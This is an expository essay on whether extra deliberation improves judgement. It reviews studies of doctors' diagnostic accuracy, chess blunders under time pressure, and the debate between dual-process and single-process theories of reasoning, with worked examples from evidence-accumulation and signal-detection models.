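In *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (2014), Norman, Sherbino and colleagues had residents, qualified doctors still in training, diagnose 20 written cases on a computer. They told the 96 residents who took part in 2010 to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the 108 who took part in 2011 to be careful, thorough and reflective.

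In *Disrupting Diagnostic Reasoning*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015) improved on this design by randomly assigning doctors instructions to work quickly or slowly. Their 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians also diagnosed 20 written cases, some with interruptions.

| Trial | Time per case, quick | Time per case, careful | Right diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | 69 seconds | 89 seconds | 44.5% when quick, 45.0% when careful |
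| Monteiro and colleagues | 55 seconds | 73 seconds | No reliable difference |

Interruptions added about 8 seconds per case and did not affect accuracy either.

A rough calculation from the first trial gives a 95 percent range for the effect of the careful instruction from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 4, so the trial could have missed a small benefit. The true range is probably a little wider, because this calculation treats every diagnosis as independent.

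Mamede and Schmidt object that 20 extra seconds is too little for careful reflection. The quick group also had more than a minute per case, which left time to deliberate. Novices made more errors under harsher pressure in a 2016 experiment by Alqahtani and colleagues, in which the researchers kept telling them that they were falling behind, although anxiety may have contributed.

Experience made a much bigger difference. The emergency physicians in Monteiro and colleagues' trial got 71 percent of diagnoses right, compared with 43 percent for the residents, and took 11 seconds less per case. Experience can't be randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In most studies, accuracy declines slightly with a doctor's age, so more years in practice don't keep improving it.

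Wrong diagnoses also tend to take longer than right ones. In Norman and colleagues' trial, the average difference was 17 seconds. The slower doctors may have been the weaker ones, so Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, compared right and wrong diagnoses made by the same 117 residents. The right ones took 115 seconds on average and the wrong ones 129. This doesn't show that thinking longer causes errors, because hard cases both take longer and are easier to get wrong.

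Staal and colleagues also wanted to know whether biased errors are fast. They first showed residents cases of one disease, then asked them to diagnose similar-looking cases of another. The first cases did not reliably mislead them. The few errors that matched the earlier disease took 115 seconds, the same as correct diagnoses, while other errors took 136 seconds. The difference between the two kinds of error could be due to chance, but if it is real, a biased diagnosis may come to mind as easily as a correct one, leaving doctors with little warning that they should slow down.

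Mamede and Schmidt report that in a large study of residents' answers in an American certification exam, faster answers were more often right on simple cases and among less able residents. On complex cases, slower answers were more often right. The most able residents seemed to benefit from reflection on both simple and complex cases, perhaps because they had more knowledge to draw on.

### Making doctors look for contrary evidence

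Mamede and Schmidt think reflection works much better when doctors have specific instructions. In several of their studies, doctors followed these steps:

1. Read the case and quickly write down the most likely diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it, the findings that speak against it, and any findings that it predicts but the case doesn't mention.
3. List alternative diagnoses and do the same for each.
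4. Decide on a final diagnosis.

Suppose a man has chest pain and the doctor first thinks of a heart attack. In step 2, the doctor has to write down that the man's pain gets worse when he breathes in and eases when he leans forward. Neither finding is typical of a heart attack, but both fit pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart.

In *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses* (Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte, 2008), 42 medical residents in Brazil diagnosed 16 cases, some by recognising a pattern and some by reflecting. Reflection improved accuracy on complex cases and made no difference on simple ones. Averaged over all the cases, the benefit was not statistically significant.

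In that experiment and another with residents, the gains on complex cases were close to 40 percent or more, according to Mamede and Schmidt's review. These seem to be relative gains, so a 40 percent improvement would take a doctor from, say, 40 correct diagnoses in 100 to 56. In other experiments, structured reflection removed the effect of availability bias, so doctors did as well as they did on cases where nothing had misled them.

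Their review also suggests that doctors need to go back to the evidence for the procedure to work, and that it helps to start from a diagnosis. When residents examined a simulated patient's heart and then went through a checklist, the checklist helped only if they could examine the simulator again. Students who had to list a case's features before considering any diagnosis did no better than students who judged by similarity to earlier cases, and they noticed more features that pointed to the wrong disease.

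The content of a checklist matters too. In a study by Shimizu and colleagues, medical students improved on complex cases when they used a list of possible diagnoses. They did not improve when the checklist asked about their own thinking, for example whether a bias had affected their judgement.

That result casts some doubt on the idea that doctors should learn to recognise biases, and Lambe and colleagues describe similar results. Warning doctors about misleading details did not improve their diagnoses, but having them remove a misleading detail and think again did. In two other studies, telling doctors to consider alternatives helped. Croskerry's advice to consider other diagnoses therefore has better support than his advice to watch for biases.

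But the success of structured reflection also poses a problem for the view that errors mostly reflect missing knowledge. A resident who corrects a diagnosis by rereading the same case must already have had the knowledge needed. According to Health Imaging's *JAMA: Reflective reasoning hones diagnostic accuracy*, the researchers in a 2010 experiment on availability bias concluded that such errors come from flaws in reasoning. The two sides may be describing the same failure, since a doctor can know a fact that rules out a disease and still not think of it without a prompt. Better knowledge can also prevent biased errors. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* reports that teaching physicians the features that separate similar-looking diseases protected them against bias.

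### How strong the medical evidence is

Lambe and colleagues reviewed 28 studies with 2,732 participants. Five tested guided reflection, and all found some benefit, though one found it only for complex cases. Overlapping research teams ran four of the five. Seven other studies tested general instructions to doctors or students about how to reason, and five of those found no significant difference.

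Guided reflection also takes longer than giving a first impression, and Lambe and colleagues say researchers have not yet separated the benefit of the steps from the benefit of the extra time. The trials by Norman, Monteiro and their colleagues suggest that 20 seconds on its own does little, but several minutes might do more.

In a 2019 meta-analysis that included 44 studies of various training methods, Shivesh Prakash, Ruth Sladek and Lambert Schuwirth estimated that guided reflection improves diagnosis by 0.38 standard deviations (95 percent range 0.23 to 0.52). An improvement of that size would move an average doctor ahead of about 65 percent of doctors who didn't reflect. In *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), Staal, Hooftman and colleagues pooled studies of a wider range of tools that doctors could use at work and found a smaller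 benefit, about 0.2 standard deviations.

Results for medical students vary. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, neither a short nor a long version of guided reflection produced more accurate diagnoses than first impressions. Lambe (2018), in *Dual Process Interventions for Diagnostic Reasoning Among Medical Students and Junior Doctors*, adds that the students seldom changed their minds. Yet *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* reports a substantial gain among students diagnosing skin conditions. This is surprising because such diagnoses depend heavily on visual recognition, and describing a face can make witnesses worse at recognising it. However, the students could still look at the skin while they reflected, whereas the witnesses had to rely on memory.

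Doctors may not reflect unless someone makes them. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, residents who had practised the procedure were no more accurate on later cases when nobody prompted them to use it. Mamede and Schmidt describe an experiment in which residents could choose which of their diagnoses to reconsider. They revised only 8 percent, and their average score rose from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2. They chose sensibly, since the diagnoses they revised had been much worse than the rest, but they changed only 28 of the 158 that were completely wrong.

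Almost all of this evidence comes from written cases, and only one of the 28 studies in Lambe and colleagues' review tested its method in a hospital. The writer of a case has already picked out the relevant facts and made sure that there is one right answer. A doctor in a clinic has to decide what to ask, and may have no full description to reread, but can order a test or look something up when in doubt. The residents in Staal and colleagues' study wanted to consult at least one other source in 63 percent of cases, but had to answer without doing so. Reflection could therefore do more good in a clinic than in written cases, if it leads doctors to seek information they lack.

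### First moves and considered moves in chess

Researchers have a clearer standard for mistakes in chess because a chess engine, a program that plays far better than any person, can rate every possible move. It usually rates moves in pawns, so a move that loses half a pawn's worth of advantage is a small mistake and one that loses three pawns' worth is a blunder. All the information is on the board, whereas in medicine a later test result can change the answer.

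In 2012, Jerad Moxley and colleagues used a chess engine to compare the move players first preferred with the move they chose after thinking. The problems were tactical, with one clearly best move. Both experts and less skilled players chose better moves after thinking, whether the problems were easy, medium or difficult. *Is the power of intuition overrated?* (eSchool News, 2012) presents the study as evidence against Malcolm Gladwell's suggestion in *Blink* that people are sometimes better off trusting intuition than thinking.

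Strong chess players gained from reflection even on easy problems, while doctors gained nothing from it on simple cases. A likely reason is that chess players can test a move by imagining the opponent's replies. A player who looks far enough ahead will see that a move loses the queen, but a doctor can't tell just by thinking whether a patient's blood test will be positive. A tactical chess problem is more like the bat-and-ball problem, whose answer anyone can check against the question.

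*When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) compared tactical chess positions with strategic ones, where a move's benefits appear only in the long run. Players gave a quick choice, then other candidate moves, then their best choice. Less skilled players were more vulnerable in tactical positions than in strategic ones, especially under time pressure. When researchers repeated the study with slightly weaker players, their first ideas were not clearly better than later ones, so these players had less reason to trust them.

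### Blunders in fast and slow games

Problems chosen by researchers may exaggerate the value of thinking, because players know there is something to find. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst avoided this in 2003 by using a chess engine to look for blunders in hundreds of real games. They compared the same 23 grandmasters in slow and rapid games. The grandmasters made about 5 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games and about 7 in rapid games, and the rapid blunders were also larger. If a game lasts 40 moves, the difference is roughly one extra blunder per player in every dozen rapid games.

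The grandmasters also played rapid games without seeing the board. They had to remember where every piece was, yet they did not blunder reliably more often than in ordinary rapid games. Having to remember a few dots while solving the bat-and-ball problem can make a novice get it wrong, but grandmasters have had years of practice at holding chess positions in mind.

Chabris and Hearst did not assign players to fast or slow games at random, and grandmasters may prepare more thoroughly for slow ones. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), which compares individual moves, also links time pressure to errors. Players with more time left on the clock chose fewer moves that were worse than the engine's. However, moves that players spent longer on were more likely to be worse than the engine's. The doctors' slow diagnoses were also more often wrong. Both results are probably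 due to people spending longest on the decisions they find hardest.

### When players choose to think

A good player also has to decide when thinking is worth the time. Evan Russek and colleagues studied this in a large collection of online games, using an engine to estimate how much a player could gain from looking further ahead. Thinking helps if a deeper search finds a move worth, say, a pawn more than the move that looked best at first, but gains nothing if the search picks the same move. Players spent more time in positions where they could gain more from further calculation, and this link was stronger among better players. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) uses the link to justify treating thinking time as a choice.

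Players don't use their time perfectly, though. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) examined fast online games between expert players, rated 2000 or higher. They thought longest when the engine's preferred move was only about a tenth of a pawn better than the second-best move. Choosing the second-best move in such a position does little harm, so they probably spent some of that time on decisions that hardly mattered. The two results are compatible, because other moves in the same position could still be blunders.

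An engine's rating is also a limited standard, because it doesn't show whether a person could defend the position. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) examined positions that an engine rates as equal but in which one side does better when people play. Players on the side that tends to do worse took 67 percent longer over their moves, even after allowing for the time limits and the stage of the game, presumably because their moves were harder to find. A move that the engine rates as losing a tenth of a pawn may therefore still be a good choice if it makes the next ten moves easier.

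### How the gains compare with those on puzzles

Instructions to think carefully made much less difference to doctors than to the people who answered puzzles online for Lawson and colleagues, but knowledge or experience made a large difference to both groups.

| People and task | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants, puzzles with lures | Told to reflect, or to give their first answer | 9.4 points more right answers |
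| Residents, written cases | Told to be careful, or to be quick | 0.5 points more right answers |
| Untrained adults, bat-and-ball problems | Read an explanation of the solution, or did not | About 40 points more right answers |
| Doctors, written cases | Emergency physicians, or residents | 28 points more right answers |
| Grandmasters, real games | Slow games, or rapid games | About 2 fewer blunders per 1,000 moves |

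The first two rows compare similar instructions, but their results differ by too much to be due to chance. The difference has at least two plausible causes. The slow group took 64 percent longer than the fast group on the puzzles, while the careful residents took only 29 percent longer than the quick ones. Also, the puzzles all had a strongly tempting wrong answer, whereas many patients have the condition they first appear to have.

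Slow games cut the grandmasters' blunders by more than a quarter. The gain looks tiny in absolute terms because grandmasters rarely blunder at any speed. On the puzzles, the slow group made about a fifth fewer errors than the fast group. Extra thinking still helped the grandmasters, although their expertise left far fewer errors for it to correct.

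## Whether the results require two kinds of process

Extra thinking changed at least some answers in most of the groups that researchers have tested, from people solving puzzles online to grandmasters. This could happen whether or not deliberation is a different kind of process from intuition. In De Neys's analogy, dual-process theorists have traditionally held that intuition and deliberation run on different engines, while single-process theorists think that one engine runs at different intensities. Pressing the accelerator makes the car go faster either way, so you can't tell from its speed how many engines it has.

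### What the critics object to

Magda Osman wrote in 2004 that "evidence used to support dual theories is consistent with single-system accounts". According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), her single system uses mental representations whose properties vary continuously. In 2009 Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul complained that dual-process theories lack conceptual clarity, and that the features on the usual lists, such as fast, automatic and unconscious, don't always occur together. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer quantified this complaint in 2011. Six pairs of opposite features can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and they argued that a dual-process theory allows only two of them, which would rule out deliberation that is quick and careless.

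Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also argued that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules. In the marble problem, "choose the tray with more red marbles" is a rule, and so is "choose the tray with the larger share of red marbles". People who pick the wrong tray may just have used the easier rule.

Evans and Stanovich accept part of this criticism. They agree that the theories have too many labels, many of them vague, and that lists of features, including Stanovich's own, have misled people. But they reply that a theory needs only one feature that always separates the two kinds of thinking, and for them that feature is the use of working memory to reason about suppositions. They also rightly point out that two kinds of thinking can both follow rules and still depend on different mechanisms, just as an abacus and a calculator follow the same rules of addition.

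Their definition is hard to apply, though, because it allows intuition to make minimal demands on working memory rather than none. As De Neys points out, the theory sets no threshold, in seconds or in memory used, at which intuition becomes deliberation. Without one, a difference in kind would look much the same as a difference of degree.

### Evidence for different mechanisms

Evans and Stanovich think their critics ignore the best evidence. When people judge syllogisms in a hurry or while remembering something else, their accuracy falls and their beliefs influence them more. If the pressure only made the task harder, people would guess more, which would weaken the influence of belief. People doing the Wason card task under pressure are also more likely to choose the cards that the rule mentions. These results show that pressure does more than add random errors. But a single process could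 produce them too if believability affected it before logic did, because a person who had to stop early would then rely mostly on belief.

Brain imaging gives somewhat better evidence. In studies that Evans and Stanovich cite, parts of the right prefrontal cortex linked to mental control were active when people set their beliefs aside and followed the logic. They also cite the neuroscientist Matthew Lieberman, who argued that if conscious reasoning were just more of the same process, the same brain regions should work harder. The studies he reviewed found activity in different regions instead. But a single process may also use more of the brain as a problem gets longer. For example, adding seven numbers requires remembering a running total, while adding two does not, though both are addition.

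Right answers can also differ in whether people can explain them. Bago and De Neys asked people to justify their answers to the bat-and-ball problem. According to De Neys, those who were right after deliberating typically could, but many who were right at the first attempt struggled. An intuitive "5 cents" therefore seems to lack something that a deliberate one has, though a half-finished calculation might also be hard to explain.

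### What prompts people to deliberate

Nobody deliberates about everything, so something has to prompt people to start. Sometimes another person tells them they are wrong, but people also start without being told, and De Neys argues that traditional dual-process theories can't explain how. He traces this to their assumption, which he calls exclusivity, that only deliberation can produce the right answer to a conflict problem. If that were so, someone who had thought only of the lure would have no other answer to compare it with, and so no reason to doubt it.

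He considers five ways in which theorists might deal with this:

- **Deliberation watches for conflict.** To notice that the lure differs from the deliberate answer, a person would already have to have worked out the deliberate answer.
- **A little deliberation does the watching.** If a little is enough to find the right answer, finding it doesn't take hard thinking after all.
- **A third system compares the other two.** It would still need a deliberate answer to compare with the lure.
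- **Both kinds of thinking always run.** People would waste working memory on easy questions. They would also have to wait for the slower answer every time or act without it.
- **People never start by themselves.** This is consistent, but it can't explain those who solve the problem without any prompting.

De Neys concludes that theorists must accept either that the right answer can also come to mind intuitively and conflict with the tempting wrong answer, or that people have no reliable way of telling when to deliberate.

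His case against a little deliberation has a gap, because people can discover that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, ruling out the lure is easier than finding the answer. A habit of making rough checks could therefore prompt people to deliberate even if only deliberation could produce the right answer. Meyer and Frederick's results fit this explanation, since people slowed down when the lure failed by a wider margin.

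De Neys also relies on the two-response experiments, in which most people whose final answer was correct had also answered correctly at first. He admits that experiments like these can never strictly refute exclusivity, because its defenders can say that people still deliberated a little, no matter how tight the deadline or how heavy the memory load.

### Competing intuitions

In the model that De Neys proposes instead, a problem can bring several answers to mind intuitively, each with a strength from 0 to 1. The strength depends mainly on how much practice a person has had. When two answers compete, the person's uncertainty is

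*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|

where *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the two strengths, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. The person starts to deliberate when *U* reaches a threshold.

In the marble problem, suppose the threshold is 0.8 (the model doesn't fix a value). If the large tray's pull has a strength of 0.9 and the small tray's 0.3, then *U* = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the person chooses the large tray without deliberating, perhaps with a slight doubt. If the strengths are 0.7 and 0.6, then *U* = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the person stops to think. The first case shows how the model can explain why some people who give the lure show signs of conflict detection but don't correct themselves.

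Deliberation changes the strengths, and the person stops when *U* falls below the threshold again. In the second case, working out that the chances are 9 and 10 percent might reduce the large tray's strength from 0.7 to 0.2. *U* then falls to 0.6, and the person chooses the small tray. But somebody who thinks of an argument for the large tray might raise its strength to 0.95. *U* then falls to 0.65, and the person stops deliberating and wrongly chooses the large tray.

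De Neys says the formula is probably too simple. Two weak intuitions of 0.1 produce the same uncertainty as two strong ones of 0.9, because *U* is 1 in both cases. He suggests multiplying *U* by both strengths, which gives 0.01 for the weak pair and 0.81 for the strong pair. But if nothing comes to mind, both strengths are zero and the product is too, which would mean that people never start thinking about an entirely unfamiliar problem. The original formula correctly gives the maximum uncertainty in that case.

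It is also unclear how to measure the strengths separately from the answers and hesitations they are meant to explain. If researchers can choose the strengths after seeing the results, the model will fit almost any result. But it does make a testable prediction about learning. As practice strengthens the right answer, that answer should first become as strong as the lure and then stronger, so people should deliberate more for a while and then less. The few people who worked out the solution during Raoelison and De Neys's 50 bat-and-ball problems showed roughly this pattern.

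### Replies from other researchers

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 34 commentaries by more than 60 researchers and a reply by De Neys. Stanovich and Toplak objected that they had rejected exclusivity since at least 2000. De Neys replied that Stanovich had still assumed in articles from 2000 and 2013 that right answers to such problems need deliberation, but he agreed that both Stanovich and Evans have since dropped the assumption. Either way, leading defenders of dual-process theory no longer claim that only deliberation can produce a right answer when a problem has a lure.

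Exclusivity does hold for unfamiliar problems. The philosopher Keith Frankish pointed out that when no answer comes to mind, only deliberation can supply one, and De Neys agreed. For example, most people can multiply 17 by 258 only by deliberating.

Simon Handley, Omid Ghasemi and Michał Białek suggested that people's correct intuitions may be right for the wrong reasons, for example because people respond to words that an argument repeats. De Neys thinks it unlikely that people have accidentally picked up such cues on so many kinds of problem. They need not have done so by accident, though, because practice could teach them a pattern that valid arguments often share without teaching them the logic. This would fit the results of Ghasemi and colleagues.

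Other commentators doubted that the model explains when people deliberate. Low, Butterfill and Michael suggested that people start deliberating when thinking feels difficult. De Neys answered that this doesn't explain why thinking feels difficult, which is a fair reply for problems with a lure, since the lure comes to mind easily. Lee and Morewedge reported that making people consider a wider range of possible values in an anchoring task did not make their answers more accurate, although their uncertainty should have led them to deliberate. De Neys replied that the participants may have deliberated only to justify their first answer. That is possible, so researchers can't test the model by accuracy alone and also need to record how long people think.

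Several commentators wanted to abandon the dual-process framework. David Melnikoff and John Bargh had argued in 2018 that it holds back research. De Neys agrees that no evidence shows intuition and deliberation differ in kind, but he finds the framework useful for organising research. He had gone further in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking* (2021), where he argued that settling the debate would be irrelevant for psychologists. He also points out that single-process theories, like dual-process ones, have to explain what prompts people to think harder.

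### One process that gathers evidence

Several commentators recommended a family of models in which a person gathers evidence until one answer is far enough ahead, like the running tally that explained why hard choices are slow. The "drift" is the average rate at which evidence builds up for one answer over the other, and the "threshold" is how far ahead an answer has to be. Deliberating can then simply mean setting a higher threshold. *Response time models separate single- and dual-process accounts of memory-based decisions* explains that a higher threshold makes decisions slower and more consistent.

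More consistent decisions are not always more accurate. Suppose the tally starts at zero, the person gives the right answer if it reaches *a* and the lure if it reaches −*a*, the drift is *v*, and *s* is the amount of random noise in the evidence. The probability of a right answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*/*s*²))

With *s* = 1, doubling the threshold has these effects:

| What the evidence favours | Right answers, *a* = 1 | Right answers, *a* = 2 |
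|---|---|---|
| The right answer (*v* = 0.5) | 73% | 88% |
| The lure (*v* = −0.5) | 27% | 12% |

In both cases, the person takes more than three times as long on average with the higher threshold. Thinking longer makes them more likely to choose whichever answer the evidence favours. Someone who has misread the bat-and-ball problem, and so keeps finding support for 10 cents, is therefore less likely to answer correctly if they think longer.

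A single process of this kind can also produce the pattern that the corrective view predicts. *Parallel and serial task processing in the PRP paradigm* explains that the tally can start closer to one threshold than to the other. If it starts at −0.5, nearer the lure, and the evidence favours the right answer as before (*v* = 0.5), the person is right 46 percent of the time with a threshold of 1 and 79 percent of the time with a threshold of 2. An observer would see quick answers that were wrong slightly more often than right and slow answers that were mostly right, and might well conclude that deliberation had overridden an intuition.

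The same process can produce results like those of the two-response experiments. Suppose people give their first answer when the tally reaches 1 in either direction, then continue from there until it reaches 2. Suppose also that nobody has a head start, and that the evidence favours the right answer on half the problems and the lure on the other half.

| First answer | Second answer | Single-process model | Bago and De Neys's syllogisms |
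|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 40% | 48% |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 6% |
| Right | Right | 40% | 42% |
| Right | Wrong | 10% | 4% |

In the model, 80 percent of the correct final answers were correct from the start, which is between the figures for the base-rate problems and the syllogisms. This similarity shows that the two-response results, though strong evidence against exclusivity, don't establish whether there is one kind of process or two. It isn't evidence that people think as the model does, because the model's numbers were chosen for convenience.

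Changing the threshold can make people look as if they have switched strategy. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes a model by Lee and Cummins in which people consider clues in order, starting with the most reliable. Suppose three experts predict which of two shares will do better, and their mistakes are independent. One, who is right 80 percent of the time, chooses share A. The others, who are right 75 and 70 percent of the time, both choose share B. Somebody with a low threshold stops after the best expert, when the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of A, and chooses A. Somebody with a high threshold listens to all three and chooses B, because the other two experts together favour B by 7 to 1 (3 × 7/3), which makes the overall odds 7 to 4 in favour of B. The two people differ only in how much evidence they want, although they seem to follow different rules.

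These models describe only how people choose between answers that are already available, and the multiple-choice problems in most two-response experiments provide those answers. A tally of evidence can't explain how a person who faces the bat-and-ball problem without options comes up with 5 cents.

### How strict people are

Rachel Stephens, John Dunn and Brett Hayes have studied the question using signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study perception and memory. In the theory's simplest form, each argument feels more or less strong to a person. Valid arguments feel stronger on average than invalid ones, but the two groups overlap, and the person accepts any argument that feels stronger than some cut-off.

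A change in the cut-off can look like a change in how people reason. Suppose the strength of invalid arguments averages 0 and that of valid ones averages 1, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, a person accepts 69 percent of valid arguments and 31 percent of invalid ones. If an instruction to be logical raises the cut-off to 1.5, the person accepts only 7 percent of invalid arguments and seems to have overcome a bias. But the person now accepts only 31 percent of valid arguments. If half the arguments are valid, accuracy has fallen from 69 to 62 percent, and the person is no better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

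Some results require more than one scale of strength. If people have only one scale, with the same spread for every argument, an argument that they accept more often than another under a lenient cut-off should also be accepted more often under a strict one. Thompson and colleagues' students could judge the same arguments by belief or by logic. They should accept a believable but invalid argument more often than an unbelievable valid one when judging by belief, and less often when judging by logic, at least if they can follow both instructions.

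Conflicts between belief and logic would show that people use two kinds of information, but one process could use both and give them different weights. Evans and Stanovich accept this, which is why they also rely on evidence from memory loads, brain imaging and differences in ability. In their commentary on De Neys, Hayes, Stephens and Dunn opposed the dual-process framework and recommended models of evidence accumulation.

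### Fitting one model to intuitive and deliberate choices

Researchers can test the single-process view more directly by fitting the same precise model to intuitive and deliberate decisions. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) had 128 people make 60 choices between two imaginary shares. For each choice, four experts predicted whether each share would do well, and participants could see how often each expert had been right before. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to decide intuitively and as fast as possible or to take their time and reflect.

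They compared several explanations of how people chose between two shares. Participants might follow the best expert who favoured one share over the other, count the good predictions for each share, or add up the predictions and give more weight to better experts. Another explanation was a network model called parallel constraint satisfaction, in which experts and shares are connected points that strengthen or weaken one another until the network stops changing. As one share moves ahead, the experts who recommended it also gain influence. The model predicts that people will decide quickly and confidently when the experts mostly agree.

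| | Told to decide intuitively | Told to deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 5.6 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
| Choices that were statistically best | 87% | 91% |
| Choices that the fitted network model predicted | 91% | 95% |
| Correlation between predicted and actual times | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The network model best fitted 59 percent of participants, and weighted adding best fitted 28 percent. The network model fitted the deliberate group slightly better, whereas it should have fitted that group worse if deliberation meant a switch to step-by-step rules. The mix of strategies did not differ reliably between the groups. People also decided faster when the experts agreed, although they had the same number of predictions to add up, which suggests that few of them were adding the predictions one at a time.

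This is good evidence that telling people to deliberate need not change how they combine information, but weaker evidence about deliberation in general. The problems had no lure, and everything people needed was on the screen. With 128 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change in strategy. Every strategy also predicted about 80 percent or more of the choices, so telling the strategies apart depended heavily on response times and confidence. Forst and Glöckner say that other tasks may involve different processes and that a model they did not test might fit as well. Because they told everyone either to be quick or to take their time, hurrying could account for the difference in accuracy.

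The researchers did not fit a model with a threshold for evidence, but they argue that their results count against one. Under such a model, people who wait for more evidence should end up more confident, but the two groups were equally confident.

*Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (Glöckner and Jekel, 2026) reports a similar result for people with high and low scores on a seven-problem CRT. The study reanalysed about 61,600 choices between shares by 249 people. Higher scorers made better choices (correlation 0.32), though intelligence accounted for more than half of this relationship. The network model predicted 84 percent of choices by people who scored zero and 91 percent by people who solved all seven problems. Low scorers were no more likely than high scorers to rely on simple rules.

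If reflective people set a higher threshold, they should also take longer and feel more confident. Neither time nor confidence was related to CRT scores (correlations of −0.03 and 0.03). Glöckner and Jekel take this as evidence against the standard threshold models. The result for time is not decisive, because reflective people might also gather evidence faster. Doubling the drift (the average rate at which evidence accumulates) from 0.5 to 1 and raising the threshold from 1 to 1.14 would leave the average time almost unchanged but increase accuracy from 73 to 91 percent. The result for confidence is harder to explain with those models.

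### Observations that would separate the theories

Bago and De Neys saw too few corrections to tell whether a memory load during the second answer prevents them. Questions like the one about Moses would test this better, because people correct their answers to them more often. If a load during only the second answer prevented corrections, that would favour a separate process that needs working memory. If it made no difference, that would favour a single process that makes little use of working memory.

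Mouse movements could also help to distinguish one process from two. Travers and colleagues found that people who solved CRT problems moved the mouse towards the lure before moving it to the correct answer. If a single process gives the lure a head start, evidence for the correct answer should build up from the beginning, so the hand should on average drift back gradually. If a separate process starts later, the hand should turn abruptly after a delay. Researchers would have to examine individual movements to tell the difference, because averaging many abrupt turns made at different moments also produces a smooth curve.

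The two kinds of process might also differ in whether they can produce a new answer. Researchers could give people unfamiliar problems without any options, and test whether people under a memory load can still produce the right answer or can only recognise it. If the load stopped people from producing answers but hardly affected how well they recognised them, a model in which people only weigh the available options would be incomplete. A single-process theorist could reply that producing an answer just takes more of the same resources. To answer that, researchers would also need a task that interferes with recognition but not with production.

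Choices alone may help distinguish one-process from two-process theories if both are precise enough. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) combines an intuitive system that chooses each option in proportion to its appeal with a deliberate system that always chooses the best one. The combination predicts patterns of choice that existing models do not. However, real people can reach a worse answer by deliberating, so if the predictions failed, the cause might be the assumption of perfect deliberation rather than the idea of two systems.
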